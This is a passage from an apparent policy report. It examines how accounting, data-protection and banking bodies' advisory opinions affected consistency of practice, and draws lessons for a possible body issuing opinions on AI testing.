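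All of this measures the guidance the committee supplied, not whether any company changed its accounts. The best evidence of such changes comes from individual cases.

### The cost of setting up cloud software

Companies increasingly pay to use software that runs on the supplier's servers, known as software as a service. Setting it up can be expensive. Suppose a company pays €5 million to adapt a system that it will use under a five-year contract. If it records the €5 million as an asset, it can spread the cost over the contract at €1 million a year, but if it records an expense, the first year's profit falls by the full amount.

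The committee dealt with subscription fees first, concluding in March 2019 that a customer with only a right to access the software is buying a service and has neither a lease nor a software asset. Deloitte's *Accounting for Software as a Service cost* notes that this largely endorsed what companies were already doing. High compliance with the decision would therefore be weak evidence of the committee's influence.

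Set-up costs for cloud computing were a harder test. According to Grant Thornton's *Configuration or customisation costs in a cloud computing arrangement* (2021), some companies recorded all of these costs as expenses, others recorded them all as assets, and most distinguished between types of cost. The committee published a draft answer in December 2020 and approved the final one in March 2021, so this decision came after the change of status.

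The IFRS Interpretations Committee's *Configuration or Customisation Costs in a Cloud Computing Arrangement* (2021) sets out how a customer decides whether configuring or customising a supplier's software created a separate asset, meaning something the customer controls and can keep others from using. Usually it didn't, because changing the settings of someone else's program doesn't give the customer anything of its own. If there is no asset, the customer must work out when it received the service, which depends on who did the work and whether the work is "distinct" from access to the software.

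The table applies this to the hypothetical €5 million, assuming the work is finished and the five-year contract starts at the beginning of the first year.

| What the company paid for | Treatment | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| New code that it controls and expects to use for five years | Asset, if it meets the other criteria | €1 million |
| Set-up by an outside contractor | Expense when the contractor does the work | €5 million |
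| Set-up by the supplier, distinct from access | Expense when the supplier does the work | €5 million |
| Set-up by the supplier, not distinct from access | Expense spread over the contract | €1 million |

The decision gave companies a common set of questions but did less to make their conclusions consistent. Two companies with the same €5 million bill could still report first-year costs of €1 million and €5 million if they disagreed about whether the work was distinct.

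### What companies did next

Writing for Grant Thornton, an international accounting firm, Mullins reports in *The impact of IFRIC's agenda decision on cloud computing costs* that moving set-up costs out of assets cut intangible assets by between 3% and 30% in a random sample of companies that used cloud computing. Mullins doesn't give the size of the sample, but a change that large means the decision altered some companies' accounts.

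Other companies applied the decision too broadly, to all their IT-related intangible assets, although the committee had addressed only the costs of setting up cloud software. The mistake was easy to make because invoices often bundled those costs with other services. It also fits the accounting experiments in which readers gave their own case the same treatment as the example in front of them. Expensing everything also breaks the standard, as Grant Thornton had warned, because a company must record an asset when it has one. Companies that all write off too much are therefore consistent with each other without following the decision.

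Allowing "sufficient time" also caused a temporary inconsistency. The board cleared the decision at the end of April 2021, two months before the Australian financial year ended. David H., writing for Queensland's public auditor, explained that agencies under the state treasury's reporting rules did not have to apply it that year, partly so that the whole government would change together. The auditor would also accept a delay from local governments and state-owned companies if they explained it in their accounts. For a year, two organizations with identical costs could therefore report them differently and both comply.

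The best evidence on current practice is the IASB staff paper *Potential changes to some aspects of the definition and recognition requirements* (January 2026). Most of the customers interviewed for it said they recorded cloud software costs as expenses when they incurred them. Treatments varied before 2021, so this looks like real convergence. But the staff mainly interviewed people who had already raised concerns about the subject, and relied on what those people told them.

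The staff also read the annual reports of 24 companies, 16 customers and eight suppliers, chosen mostly because their reports mentioned cloud computing often. References to cloud computing in the financial statements were limited, and only a few customers disclosed the judgments they had made. An investor usually couldn't tell from the accounts whether a company had followed the decision. An opinion on AI testing would have the same problem unless it specified what developers must disclose.

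A few companies and accounting firms told the staff that they had seen contracts written to show that the customer controlled the software, so that the customer would get the accounting result it wanted. This is the same tactic as the 74% lease, except that the test here was a concept instead of a number. So basing an opinion on a principle doesn't remove the temptation to design around it, though it may make doing so harder.

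Many of the people consulted thought the answer itself was wrong. They argued that cloud software brings a customer the same benefits as software on its own machines, so the accounting shouldn't differ so much. Some of them also sell cloud software, and as suppliers they maintained that their customers had only a right of access and controlled nothing. This inconsistency weakens their complaint somewhat, but American accounting rules have allowed companies to spread some set-up costs over the contract since a 2018 amendment, so the complaint has some basis.

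The IASB is now reconsidering the underlying standard, which dates from 1998. *Definition of intangible asset and supporting requirements (SaaS test case)* (2026), a staff paper from July, suggests that a customer's rights relate to the software itself, whether the customer downloads a copy or uses it in the cloud. The board has made no decision. If it adopts a model along those lines, companies that changed their accounts in 2021 may have to change them again.

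### Cryptocurrency

The committee's June 2019 decision on cryptocurrency met a different kind of resistance. It covered currencies such as Bitcoin, which no government or company issues and which give the holder no contractual claim on anyone. A company must treat them as inventory, like goods in a shop, if it holds them for sale in the ordinary course of business, and otherwise as an intangible asset, like a patent.

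In practice, this generally meant recording cryptocurrency at cost. A company whose €1 million of Bitcoin tripled in value would still report €1 million. According to Hardidge, more than 75% of companies had been reporting current market value, which they should now avoid. Hardidge had written to the committee to oppose the decision, and INTHEBLACK doesn't explain where the figure came from. If it is roughly right, the committee was asking most companies to abandon a shared practice. In the laboratory, advice of that kind split players who had previously all made the same choice.

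The IFRS Interpretations Committee's *Holdings of Cryptocurrencies* (2019), a staff paper, analyzes the 20 letters on the draft. Of the 15 that discussed the committee's reasoning, 11 agreed with it, a twelfth agreed that cryptocurrency met the definition of an intangible asset, and three disagreed. One of the three, from the International Air Transport Association, argued that a cryptocurrency should count as cash if people use it as cash. The staff replied that they knew of no cryptocurrency that was used widely enough or that sellers used to set prices.

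Yet 16 of the 20 wanted the board to consider writing new requirements, either instead of the decision or in addition to it. Half of those 16 accepted the committee's reading of the standards, at least on the main point, which suggests that they thought the standards themselves gave a poor answer. A committee that may only interpret the standards can't fix that, so a more careful opinion would have got the same response.

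In *Standard setting in times of technological change*, Ramassa and Leoni use four years of documents, letters and meeting recordings to explain why the committee went ahead. The board at first resisted requests for a cryptocurrency project, partly because it was unclear how the technology would develop. After national standard setters began writing their own rules, the board asked the committee for an agenda decision based on existing standards. The committee finalized it despite criticism from some board members. Ramassa and Leoni see this as the board defending its territory.

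That reading is persuasive, but defending territory can also make practice more consistent. If several countries had published different rules, companies would have had several focal points instead of one. A body that issues opinions on AI testing would face the same choice between publishing an answer it knows to be imperfect and leaving the subject to others. It would also have to work faster. Respondents suggested digital currencies to the board as a project in 2015, and the decision came in 2019. Because AI developers can rewrite their own safety frameworks, the text being interpreted could change before a 60-day comment period ended.

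### Whether auditors and regulators did the real work

One objection is that companies follow agenda decisions because they fear their auditors and securities regulators, and that the committee itself has little influence. Considerable evidence supports this. Ramassa and Quagli report that practitioners and some regulators treated the guidance as mandatory long before the 2020 handbook gave it any authority. In 2011 ESMA publicly stated that companies were expected to consider the decisions carefully.

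Accounting firms bluntly tell their clients to follow agenda decisions. KPMG warned that the decisions are "very much on the radar of regulators" and that clients should normally make any change in their next accounts. BDO's *HKFRS/IFRS Update 2026/04* (2026) says companies must apply the approach in the decisions. Large firms also have central technical units that coordinate how their offices worldwide read the standards, so one unit's reading can reach clients in many countries. In the cloud case, Mullins observed that companies kept their auditors "front of mind" because the auditors would want evidence for every judgment.

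But the same auditors and regulators were already pressing companies to follow the standards before 2021, when some companies expensed all their set-up costs, some recorded them all as an asset, and others did something in between. They had not agreed on what the standards required, and the decision gave them all the same treatment to ask for. In the model of compliance, the committee tells companies which treatment would match the others', and auditors and regulators supply the expected penalty for not using it.

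Auditors aren't a wholly separate influence either. The committee's staff ask the large firms how companies handle a question, and the firms comment on the drafts. Brian O'Donovan, whom KPMG quotes urging companies to engage with the committee's discussions, was both a member of the committee and KPMG's global head of IFRS reporting. Some decisions may do little more than record what the firms had already agreed.

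The change of status in 2020 could help separate these influences. It was roughly the reverse of Booker, since it gave the text more authority while the committee, companies and auditors stayed the same. A researcher could compare decisions published before and after that August by how many companies then changed their accounts, and how quickly. Comparing countries with strict and lax securities regulators would also help. Studies that measure practice before and after a decision seem to be very rare, if any exist, and Ramassa and Quagli describe the interpretation of these standards as under-researched.

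The IFRS Foundation's *Amendments to the Due Process Handbook* (2026) states that the 2020 changes made agenda decisions more effective in supporting consistent application, but it bases this on feedback and gives no figures on what companies did. The feedback came from people who take part in the system. They may well be right that it works better, but they are less likely to hear from a company that quietly ignored a decision.

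Most AI developers have no equivalent of an auditor, who sees the contracts and invoices, comes back every year, and can refuse to give the accounts a clean report. If companies misapplied the cloud decision even with auditors checking, developers who applied an opinion to their own tests would probably make more mistakes, and fewer people would be able to notice them.

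## The record of the European Data Protection Board

The European Data Protection Board writes its opinions for the regulators that apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, to companies and public bodies. Each EU country has at least one of these data protection authorities. Their heads make up most of the Board, so the people who vote on an opinion also run the offices that have to apply it.

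### Before 2018

The Board's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, could not overrule the national authorities that met in it. Under the EU's 1995 privacy directive, it could publish an opinion on any question about the directive, but an authority that disagreed could follow its own interpretation unless a court stopped it.

In 2012 Google merged about sixty privacy policies into one, and the Working Party asked the French authority to investigate on behalf of all its members. Google didn't make the changes that the authorities jointly asked for, so six of them opened their own proceedings. Spain fined Google €900,000 in December 2013, and France fined it €150,000 a few weeks later, the most French law then allowed for a first offense. The authorities agreed that Google had broken the rules, but a Working Party opinion could not have given them equal powers to punish it.

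The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018. It let every authority impose much larger fines and turned the Working Party into the Board.

### Opinions that authorities must or may request

Before taking certain decisions, a national data protection authority must send its draft to the Board and wait for an opinion. Article 64(1) of the GDPR lists six kinds of decision, including approving a multinational's internal rules for sending personal data abroad and setting criteria for privacy certificates. The Board has eight weeks to reply and can take six more if the subject is complex. After receiving the opinion, the authority has two weeks to tell the Board whether it will change its draft.

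Requests for opinions under Article 64(2) are optional. Any authority, the Board's chair or the European Commission may request an opinion on a matter that is of general application or has effects in more than one country. Companies and members of the public may not, whereas anyone can send a question to the accounting committee.

EDPB (2025), the Board's internal guidance, explains which questions suit this second procedure. An authority may ask about the legal issue a case raises but not about the case itself. Suppose three authorities are working on a complaint that raises a new question about purpose limitation, the rule that an organization must not reuse personal data for incompatible purposes. They may ask the Board how the rule works and use the answer in their own decision. An authority that simply dislikes where a colleague's investigation is heading must wait for the draft decision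 and object to it. It can't use an opinion to make the colleague work faster, put one case ahead of another or impose a particular penalty.

In December 2025, after two opinions that critics had found vague, the Board adopted guidance on the questions put to it. The guidance recommends narrow questions that the Board can answer in 2 to 15 pages, such as whether a provision has a given meaning in a given situation, or which factors an authority should consider at a minimum. It discourages questions that the Board could answer only case by case, without explaining how to do the analysis.

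A body advising AI developers could follow the same rule. It would say whether a biology undergraduate counts as a novice but not whether a particular model has crossed a threshold. This would keep it out of disputes about individual releases and make each answer useful to every developer. Developers would still reach their own verdicts, however, and in data protection a disputed verdict can go back to the Board.

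### How the binding fallback works

The Board's power to overrule an authority that ignores an opinion is closer to a duty than the EDPB's website suggests. Under Article 65 of the GDPR, once another authority or the Commission reports that an opinion has been ignored, the Board must adopt a binding decision, normally by a two-thirds majority. The Board's internal guidance applies this rule to both kinds of opinion. But the process starts only after such a report, so the threat of being overruled depends partly on whether authorities are willing to report each other.

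The Board can also make binding decisions in individual cross-border cases. The authority where a company has its main EU base leads the investigation and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they object and the lead authority doesn't accept their objections, the Board settles the dispute. A separate procedure covers urgent cases.

The WhatsApp case shows how far authorities can differ when they apply the same law to the same file. In 2018 the Irish authority began investigating whether WhatsApp told people enough about how it used their data. Its draft decision proposed a fine of between €30 million and €50 million. Other authorities objected, and in 2021 the Board found further violations and told the Irish authority to raise the fine, which ended up at €225 million.

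The EDPB's annual report for 2025, *Clarity in action*, lists the court cases in which the Board was a party. These cases involve eight binding decisions.

| Decision | Subject | Who challenged it |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2021 | WhatsApp's transparency | WhatsApp |
| 2/2022 | Children's data on Instagram | Meta |
| 3/2022 | Advertising on Facebook | Meta and the Irish authority |
| 4/2022 | Advertising on Instagram | Meta and the Irish authority |
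| 5/2022 | Service improvement on WhatsApp | WhatsApp and the Irish authority |
| 1/2023 | Facebook's data transfers out of the EU | Meta |
| 2/2023 | Children's data on TikTok | TikTok |
| Urgent 1/2023 | Advertising on Meta's services | Meta |

Seven of the eight binding decisions settled disputes over draft decisions, and the eighth answered an urgent request from Norway. None arose because an authority had ignored an opinion. The Irish authority had to carry out all eight, since Meta, WhatsApp and TikTok have their EU headquarters in Ireland. Cooperation broke down where the most money was at stake, as the compliance model would predict.

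The Irish authority challenged three decisions in court because the Board had also ordered it to investigate further. According to IAPP's *Court upholds EDPB's authority after challenge from Ireland's DPC*, the authority argued that the Board "does not have a general supervision role akin to national courts". The authority lost in January 2025.

### What the counts show

The Board issued 29 of the compulsory opinions in 2025 and had issued 217 since 2018. All 29 concerned either multinationals' internal rules for data transfers or national certification criteria. An authority gives up very little by changing a certification scheme at the Board's request, so high compliance with these opinions would be weak evidence of how authorities respond to advice they dislike.

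The Board adopted no binding decisions in 2025, although authorities completed 572 decisions under the cross-border procedure that year. The Board takes this as progress in building consensus. The count would also be zero if lead authorities changed their drafts because they expected to lose, in which case the binding fallback would be working without being used. It would also be zero if authorities did not object because they lacked the staff to study a colleague's draft.

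Most of the 572 were probably easy cases too, on which authorities would agree with or without opinions.

### Consent or pay

The Board's binding decisions on advertising rejected two of the legal grounds Meta had used for showing ads based on people's behavior. In November 2023 Meta switched to a third, consent, and asked Facebook and Instagram users in Europe either to agree to such ads or to pay for a subscription without them. Digital Watch's *EDPB issues opinion on ‘pay or consent’ model for behavioral advertising* reports that the Dutch, Norwegian and Hamburg authorities then asked the Board when such consent is valid.

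The Board published Opinion 08/2024 in April 2024. It concluded that large platforms would in most cases be unlikely to obtain valid consent if users could only consent or pay a fee, according to a summary from Iceland's data protection authority, Ísland.is' *The Court of Justice of the European Union rejects the claims* (2025). It also suggested that platforms consider offering an equivalent service without a fee.

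Two people who had followed the dispute closely drew opposite lessons. Max Schrems, an activist lawyer who has fought Meta for more than a decade, said in *EU regulators criticise Meta's subscription model citing binary choice* that the Board had "clarified that large platforms cannot use 'pay or okay'". The legal scholar Mikołaj Barczentewicz, quoted in ICLE's *Mikolaj Barczentewicz on the EDPR’s Pay-or-Consent Ruling*, thought the most important point was that such models "are, in principle, compatible with the GDPR".

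An authority could cite the opinion to support either approving or rejecting a platform's model, because under the opinion a model can be lawful in principle and unlawful in most real cases. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concluded that each model would need its own assessment.

The opinion was unlikely to produce matching verdicts on Meta, because Ireland leads on Meta and the three authorities that asked the question couldn't normally answer it for Meta themselves. The main ruling against Meta's model came from the Commission, which found in April 2025 that it broke the Digital Markets Act, a binding law on the largest platforms (Newman, 2025, *Meta appeals to EU top court against lower court’s ‘consent or pay’*).

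In November 2024, Meta added a free option with less personalized ads, which looks like the alternative the Board had suggested. But the Commission had already told Meta that its model appeared to break the Digital Markets Act, so the change can't be credited to the opinion alone.

The opinion also left out smaller services, such as news sites that offer readers the same choice. *Pay or Consent Models in Europe* asks whether one approach can work for every kind of service, or whether the rules should depend on how much power the provider has over its users. That is a reasonable argument for limiting the opinion to large platforms, but authorities dealing with a newspaper must decide for themselves how much of the opinion applies.

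### Training AI models on personal data

In the summer of 2024, European data protection authorities disagreed about whether an AI model contains personal data. A discussion paper from the Hamburg authority argued that large language models don't store personal data, so merely storing one doesn't fall under the GDPR. In June, at the Irish authority's request, Meta had paused its plans to train AI models on Europeans' posts. In September, the Irish authority asked the Board for an opinion.

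In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the Board held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because it may reproduce parts of that data. A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to show why. The Board also accepted that developers could sometimes rely on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require consent, if people's rights don't outweigh the company's interest. It warned that unlawful training could make later uses of the model unlawful too.

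In *The EDPB's Rorschach Test*, Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the digital rights network EDRi, compared the opinion to inkblots in which "everyone seems to see what they want to see". Domínguez de Olazábal welcomed the ruling on anonymity but thought the opinion left authorities far too much discretion. To show how authorities diverge, the essay contrasts Italy, which fined OpenAI for processing personal data without a valid legal basis, with France, whose position appeared to favor industry.

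This contrast is weak evidence against the opinion, because Italy had opened its case in 2023 and the French authority had published its draft guidance on legitimate interest months before the Board replied to Ireland. The Board needed an opinion because the two countries already disagreed. A better test is what authorities and courts did afterwards.

Meta revived its training plans in spring 2025. On 21 May the Irish authority announced that Meta had improved its notices and its objection form, and did not stop the training. Two days later the Higher Regional Court of Cologne drew on the Board's opinion in accepting legitimate interest as a legal ground, and refused a consumer group's request to block the training. After the ruling, the Hamburg authority dropped the urgent action it had been preparing against Meta and called for a common European answer instead.

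This is the best example of convergence among the Board's major opinions. A court and two authorities, one of which had been ready to act against Meta, reached the same practical result within a week. But the example concerns only one company, and the Cologne court was deciding a request for an emergency order, which gets a quicker examination than a full trial. Hamburg may also have given way because acting alone had become pointless, not because it agreed that the training was lawful.

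### Where authorities still diverge

The Board has reported on a survey in which it put its annual questions about its guidance to data protection authorities for the first time. Eighteen replied. Most publish the Board's guidelines unchanged, several also publish national versions, and a few publish only national versions. All eighteen found the Board's work valuable. But they had helped write that work, and the questions were mostly about publishing and translation, so the answers can't show whether the authorities decide similar cases alike.

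Fines aren't a reliable measure either. In 2025 Spain imposed 324 fines averaging about €140,000, Romania 102 averaging about €4,300, and Slovakia 542 averaging less than €900. Some of the gap may come from authorities treating the same offense differently, but the companies and offenses also differed. Only the cross-border procedure regularly has several authorities review the same case.

Outside critics see continuing disagreement. Domínguez de Olazábal cites the legal scholars Lisette Mustert and Cristiana Santos, who say that the Board doesn't always offer clear guidance on specific issues and that its guidance often fails to have the intended effect.

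The Board seems to accept part of this criticism. At a meeting in Helsinki in July 2025, it promised clearer guidance and more consistent enforcement. In June 2026 it launched an online form where companies and others can report authorities that contradict each other or the Board (EDPB, *Supporting GDPR consistency*). The Board won't answer individual reports, but its members will discuss them together. At a conference two weeks later, a Board official encouraged companies to use the form (Privacy Laws & Business, *EDPB invites organisations to report GDPR inconsistencies*).

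The form shows that the Board, eight years after it was set up, still thought it needed outsiders' help to find inconsistencies. It does not show how common they are. Companies that operate in several countries are well placed to notice conflicting demands, although they will probably report strict authorities more often than lenient ones. An AI testing body would need a similar way for outsiders to report inconsistencies, because a developer rarely sees how its competitors have read the same opinion.

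Opinions can't remove every difference between authorities. The Board can interpret the GDPR, but it can't rewrite the national procedures that authorities must follow, just as ESMA's guidelines couldn't give the Austrian regulator a power it lacked. The Board had long asked for legislation to align the procedures for cross-border cases. In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation that sets common steps and deadlines, and it will apply from April 2027.

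### Challenging the Board in court

Meta asked the EU's General Court in June 2024 to annul the Board's opinion on "consent or pay" and to award damages. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 27 June 2024* (2024) summarizes Meta's seven arguments, including that the Board had invented an obligation found nowhere in the GDPR, had failed to hear Meta and had not been impartial. Meta also argued that Article 64(2), which allows such opinions, was itself illegal.

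The court dismissed the case in April 2025. It found that the opinion "does not produce binding legal effects vis-à-vis third parties" (quoted in MLex's *Meta’s appeal against EU privacy watchdogs’ ‘consent or pay’ opinion rejected*, 2025), so the court could not annul it. The court also rejected the claim for damages because Meta had shown neither real damage nor a direct enough link between any damage and the opinion.

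Meta appealed, complaining of "contradictory and insufficient reasoning", according to MLex's *Meta’s appeal over ‘consent or pay’ rejection published by top EU Court* (2025). The Board's annual report lists the appeal as ongoing.

WhatsApp had more success challenging the decision that had raised its fine. The General Court had dismissed that case too, because it saw the Board's decision as only a step toward the Irish authority's final decision, which WhatsApp could challenge in Ireland. In February 2026 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned that ruling. The court's press release, *GDPR* (2026), explains that the Board's decision bound the authorities unconditionally and left them no discretion, so it directly changed WhatsApp's legal position. The court sent the case back to the General Court, which must now decide whether WhatsApp broke the rules.

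The two outcomes are consistent because a company can challenge the Board directly when the Board decides its case, but not when the Board tells authorities how to read the law. The law firm DAC Beachcroft thinks the WhatsApp judgment may open opinions to challenge as well, since the court looked at a decision's substance and not its form. That seems doubtful for Opinion 08/2024, which left each authority to assess the facts. It is more plausible for a compulsory opinion that tells one authority to change one draft.

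### Influence without review

In *Meta v EDPB and what really needs to change in the GDPR*, Barczentewicz calls the Board's guidance "quasi-legislation without accountability". Authorities treat it as mandatory and companies change their products because of it, yet courts won't examine it because it is officially only advice. The objection applies to any influential advisory body, and it becomes more serious as readers apply its advice more consistently.

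A company can get an opinion reviewed by appealing against a national decision that applies it, as the French banks did with the EBA's guidelines. Barczentewicz expects such review to be "too little, too late". Business Recorder reports that the Irish authority has collected only €17.5 million of the more than €4 billion it has fined large technology companies since 2020, because nearly all its completed investigations are tied up in lengthy court challenges.

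But that figure also shows that companies do get to court, and that most of them keep their money while they wait. A company that gives in before any authority has ruled against it lacks this route, because it has no decision to appeal.

Another defense is that the Board addresses its opinions to authorities, who are free to disagree with them, but that freedom is limited. An authority that departs from an opinion has to explain itself, as Domínguez de Olazábal points out, and any other authority can ask the Board to overrule it. These limits also affect companies.

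The WhatsApp judgment partly answers the objection, because a company can now directly challenge a binding decision by the Board. But if every authority follows an opinion, the Board does not need to issue a binding decision and the company has none to challenge, so courts are least likely to review the opinions that authorities follow most.

Public consultation before an opinion is requested could make up for some of the missing review. The Board normally invites public comment on its guidelines, but it must issue opinions within 14 weeks. Domínguez de Olazábal criticized the opinion on AI models for its rushed timetable and lopsided consultation. The Board's guidance now recommends holding any public consultation before the formal request, so that it doesn't use up the time for writing the opinion.

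Barczentewicz thinks the Board is too strict and complains that its opinions work like law, while Domínguez de Olazábal fears it is too lenient and complains that its opinions leave authorities too much room. Both complaints can be right, because authorities may feel obliged to cite an opinion but remain free to reach whatever verdict they prefer. In that case, the opinion puts pressure on companies without making their treatment more consistent.

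## Standards bodies: one voluntary text applied to the same case

Nobody can tell how much of the gap between Spanish and Romanian privacy fines comes from differences between the authorities rather than between the companies they fined. Bank supervisors and testing laboratories avoid this problem by giving many implementers the same case, so differences in the answers can't come from differences in the cases.

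### The same borrowers, rated by 32 banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes international standards for how much capital banks need. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The standards have no legal force, but the Committee's members have committed to adopting them, usually by turning them into national law, so the text is binding by the time banks apply it. The Committee's exercises therefore show how much disagreement remains when everyone follows the text, not whether people would follow a text they could ignore.

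A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. If their supervisor approves, the standards let large banks use their own models to estimate how likely a borrower is to default within a year and how much of the loan the bank would then lose. Lower estimates give a bank a higher ratio with the same capital, so it has a reason to prefer them.

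The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compared how 32 large banks rated the same governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. For some outliers, the difference was enough to move a 10% capital ratio by as much as 2 percentage points either way, though most banks fell within a narrower range.

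A bank with €10 of capital and €100 of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 10%. For the ratio to be 8%, the same loans would have to count as €125, and for it to be 12%, as about €83. An outlier at 8% would therefore be treating the loans as one and a half times as risky as an outlier at 12%.

AI developers could easily end up in the same position. They might all rank five models in the same order of danger but disagree about which ones have crossed the threshold that determines safeguards.

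The banks' estimates varied most for governments and least for companies. The Committee thought one reason might be that the borrowers in the exercise rarely default, so banks had little data to learn from. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have even less, because the disasters they try to anticipate have hardly ever happened.

### One imaginary trading portfolio

The Committee also tested how banks measure the risk of the shares, bonds, currencies and commodities they trade. The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* describes a first round with 15 banks. For a larger round in June 2013, the Committee made up several dozen portfolios and asked 17 banks in nine countries to run them through their own models for two weeks. Teams of supervisors then visited six of the banks to find out why the results differed.

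The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reports that the capital a bank would have needed for the broadest portfolio ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million, with a standard deviation of 26% of the average.

National supervisors' extra demands seem to have offset some of the disagreement in this portfolio rather than added to it. Supervisors multiply each model's result by at least 3 and can demand more. When the Committee recalculated the figures with a multiplier of 3 for everyone, the lowest and highest results stayed the same and the standard deviation rose to 30% of the average.

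Most of the variation came from choices the standards left to the banks. The main measure, value at risk, is a loss that a portfolio should exceed only 1% of the time. A bank calculates it from how the portfolio would have performed in the past, and must decide, among other things, how far back to look. The Committee recalculated the banks' figures using the same data period and making two other technical choices the same way for every bank. That removed only about a third of the variation. The rest arose because the banks had calculated different past gains and losses for the same portfolio.

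An opinion that settled the three choices would have looked thorough but left two-thirds of the disagreement unresolved. A comparable opinion on AI might fix the number of test questions, the passing score and the time limit but not how testers should prompt the model.

The banks also differed on how much risk disappears when gains in one position offset losses in another. For the broadest portfolio, their models reduced the sum of the separate risks by 60% to 87%, so €100 of risk would have become €40 at one bank and €13 at another.

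Setting a minimum for the models' results didn't help much either. The rules did this for one complicated kind of portfolio, which ten banks tested. But the banks calculated the minimum partly from their own estimates of default, and it varied more than the results of any of the models.

These figures probably understate the disagreement, since the Committee queried doubtful answers and dropped those that banks could neither confirm nor correct. They also come from hypothetical portfolios, and the Committee warned against using them to infer how much banks' actual requirements vary. With only 17 banks, it couldn't reliably rank the causes by statistics alone, so it also relied on expert judgment. There are even fewer leading AI developers, so a similar exercise with them would depend heavily on visits like those to the six banks.

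### Taking choices away from banks

The Committee planned better disclosure and more consistent approval of models, but it also restricted what banks could decide instead of only publishing a more detailed interpretation. In October 2013 it proposed fixing the data period and other settings. In 2016 it proposed ending banks' use of their own models for some kinds of lending, as JD Supra reported.

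The Basel Committee's final package, *Basel III* (2017), made reducing excessive variation in risk-weighted assets a key objective. Its bluntest tool is a floor. According to the Bundesbank's *Basel III reform*, a bank's own models can't bring its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from the Committee's standard formula. Suppose the formula gives €100 for two identical banks, and their own models give €50 and €90. The first bank must report €72.50, which cuts the gap from €40 to €17.50. The floor doesn't correct estimates that are too high.

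The Committee didn't want to remove every difference, arguing that banks could make the financial system less stable if they all modelled risk in the same way. There is a similar worry that AI developers who all run one recommended test would all miss the same danger.

### Clarifying the text or prescribing the formula

The European Banking Authority runs a similar exercise every year. EU law requires it, so the latest round covered all 43 EU banking groups that use their own models for trading risk. The authority gave them the same portfolios and compared the upper and lower quartiles of their answers, the values that cut off the highest and lowest quarter. It calculated the spread as the difference between the quartiles divided by their sum, so quartiles of €86 and €114 give a spread of 14%.

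The table combines figures from both parts of EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026). The last column converts each average spread into the ratio between the two quartiles.

| What the banks calculated | Who chose the method | Average spread | Upper quartile ÷ lower quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | The bank | 14% | 1.3 |
| Value at risk in a crisis | The bank, including which crisis | 27% | 1.7 |
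| Losses from defaults and downgrades | The bank | 43% | 2.5 |
| Main part of the standard formula | The regulator | 8% | 1.2 |

The best evidence that clarification helps comes from a more basic task, working out what each contract was worth at the start. For currency contracts, the spread fell from 19% in 2024 to 3% in 2025. The EBA attributes this mainly to a clarification of how banks should record one type of contract.

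The result is less impressive in context. The spread had also been 3% in 2022, so the clarification seems to have cleared up a recent misunderstanding, not a long-standing dispute. No bank gained anything by recording the contract differently, so this was a pure coordination problem, like choosing a common report format for AI tests.

Prescribing a formula reduced the spread more slowly. The spread was 16% in 2022, when the EBA first collected these figures, and has fallen every year since. In theory the banks' answers should be almost identical. The EBA found that the largest remaining source of variation was an instruction about currency risk that banks had interpreted differently. It also found that a bank could change its requirement substantially by putting an instrument in a different category.

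Banks differed little on the formula's final step, adding up the components. In a separate check of that step, the spread was zero for most portfolios, although a few banks deviated from the rest and only about a quarter of the banks that should have taken part did. The disagreement between banks was therefore mostly about what to put into the formula.

Banks' estimates of value at risk have also converged, from a spread of 27% in 2021. Banks' data have improved, but calmer markets may also have contributed, since the Basel Committee suspected that volatile markets had widened the spread in 2013.

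### Guidelines on estimating defaults

In 2017 the EBA finished guidelines on how banks should estimate defaults and the losses that follow. These are advisory opinions in the sense used here, backed by supervisors who can refuse to approve a bank's model. Banks were supposed to apply them from January 2022. EBA (2026) reports that in September 2025 some were still using models that didn't fully comply, and that supervisors expected the last ones to comply only during 2026.

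Estimates of default have since become more alike. For loans to companies, the gap between high and low estimates, leaving out the most extreme banks, shrank from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025. Estimates of how much banks would lose showed no clear trend. The guidelines may have contributed to the convergence, but the estimates are for banks' real loans, which differ from bank to bank. The EBA tried to separate real differences in risk from differences in modelling by comparing estimates with past default rates, but it could explain only part of the variation.

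Supervisors also judged whether each bank's departures from the benchmark were justified. In several types of lending, they found that about 10% to 13% of estimates were unjustifiably low, while the share that were unjustifiably high rarely exceeded 5%. Honest confusion should produce errors in both directions about equally often. Supervisors look harder for low estimates, which could account for some of the imbalance, but low estimates also save banks money.

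### Testing laboratories

Laboratories that measure lead in water or fat in milk have compared their results for decades. In an interlaboratory comparison, an organizer divides a well-mixed material into identical samples and sends one to each laboratory, which tests it and reports a number.

ISO 5725, a voluntary international standard, separates two kinds of variation in the results. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one person repeats a test in the same laboratory with the same equipment over a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories use the same method on identical samples. The two are related by:

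(reproducibility standard deviation)² = (repeatability standard deviation)² + (standard deviation between laboratories)²

Suppose a laboratory's repeated results have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the laboratories' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 4. The reproducibility standard deviation is √(4 + 16), or about 4.5. Two results should differ by less than 2.8 standard deviations 95% of the time, which is 5.6 points within one laboratory and 12.5 points between two. A 10-point gap would therefore be a warning sign within one laboratory but ordinary between two.

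Two AI evaluators whose scores for the same model were 10 points apart could not interpret the gap without these figures. An opinion could ask developers to run each test several times and publish the variation, which would provide at least the repeatability figure.

William Horwitz, a chemist at the US Food and Drug Administration, and two colleagues compared the results of many such trials in 1980. When a substance made up nearly all of a sample, the standard deviation between laboratories was about 2% of the average. It was about 16% when the substance made up one part in a million and 45% at one part in a billion. The substance and the technique made surprisingly little difference. When a single laboratory repeated a test, its results typically varied between half and two-thirds as much.

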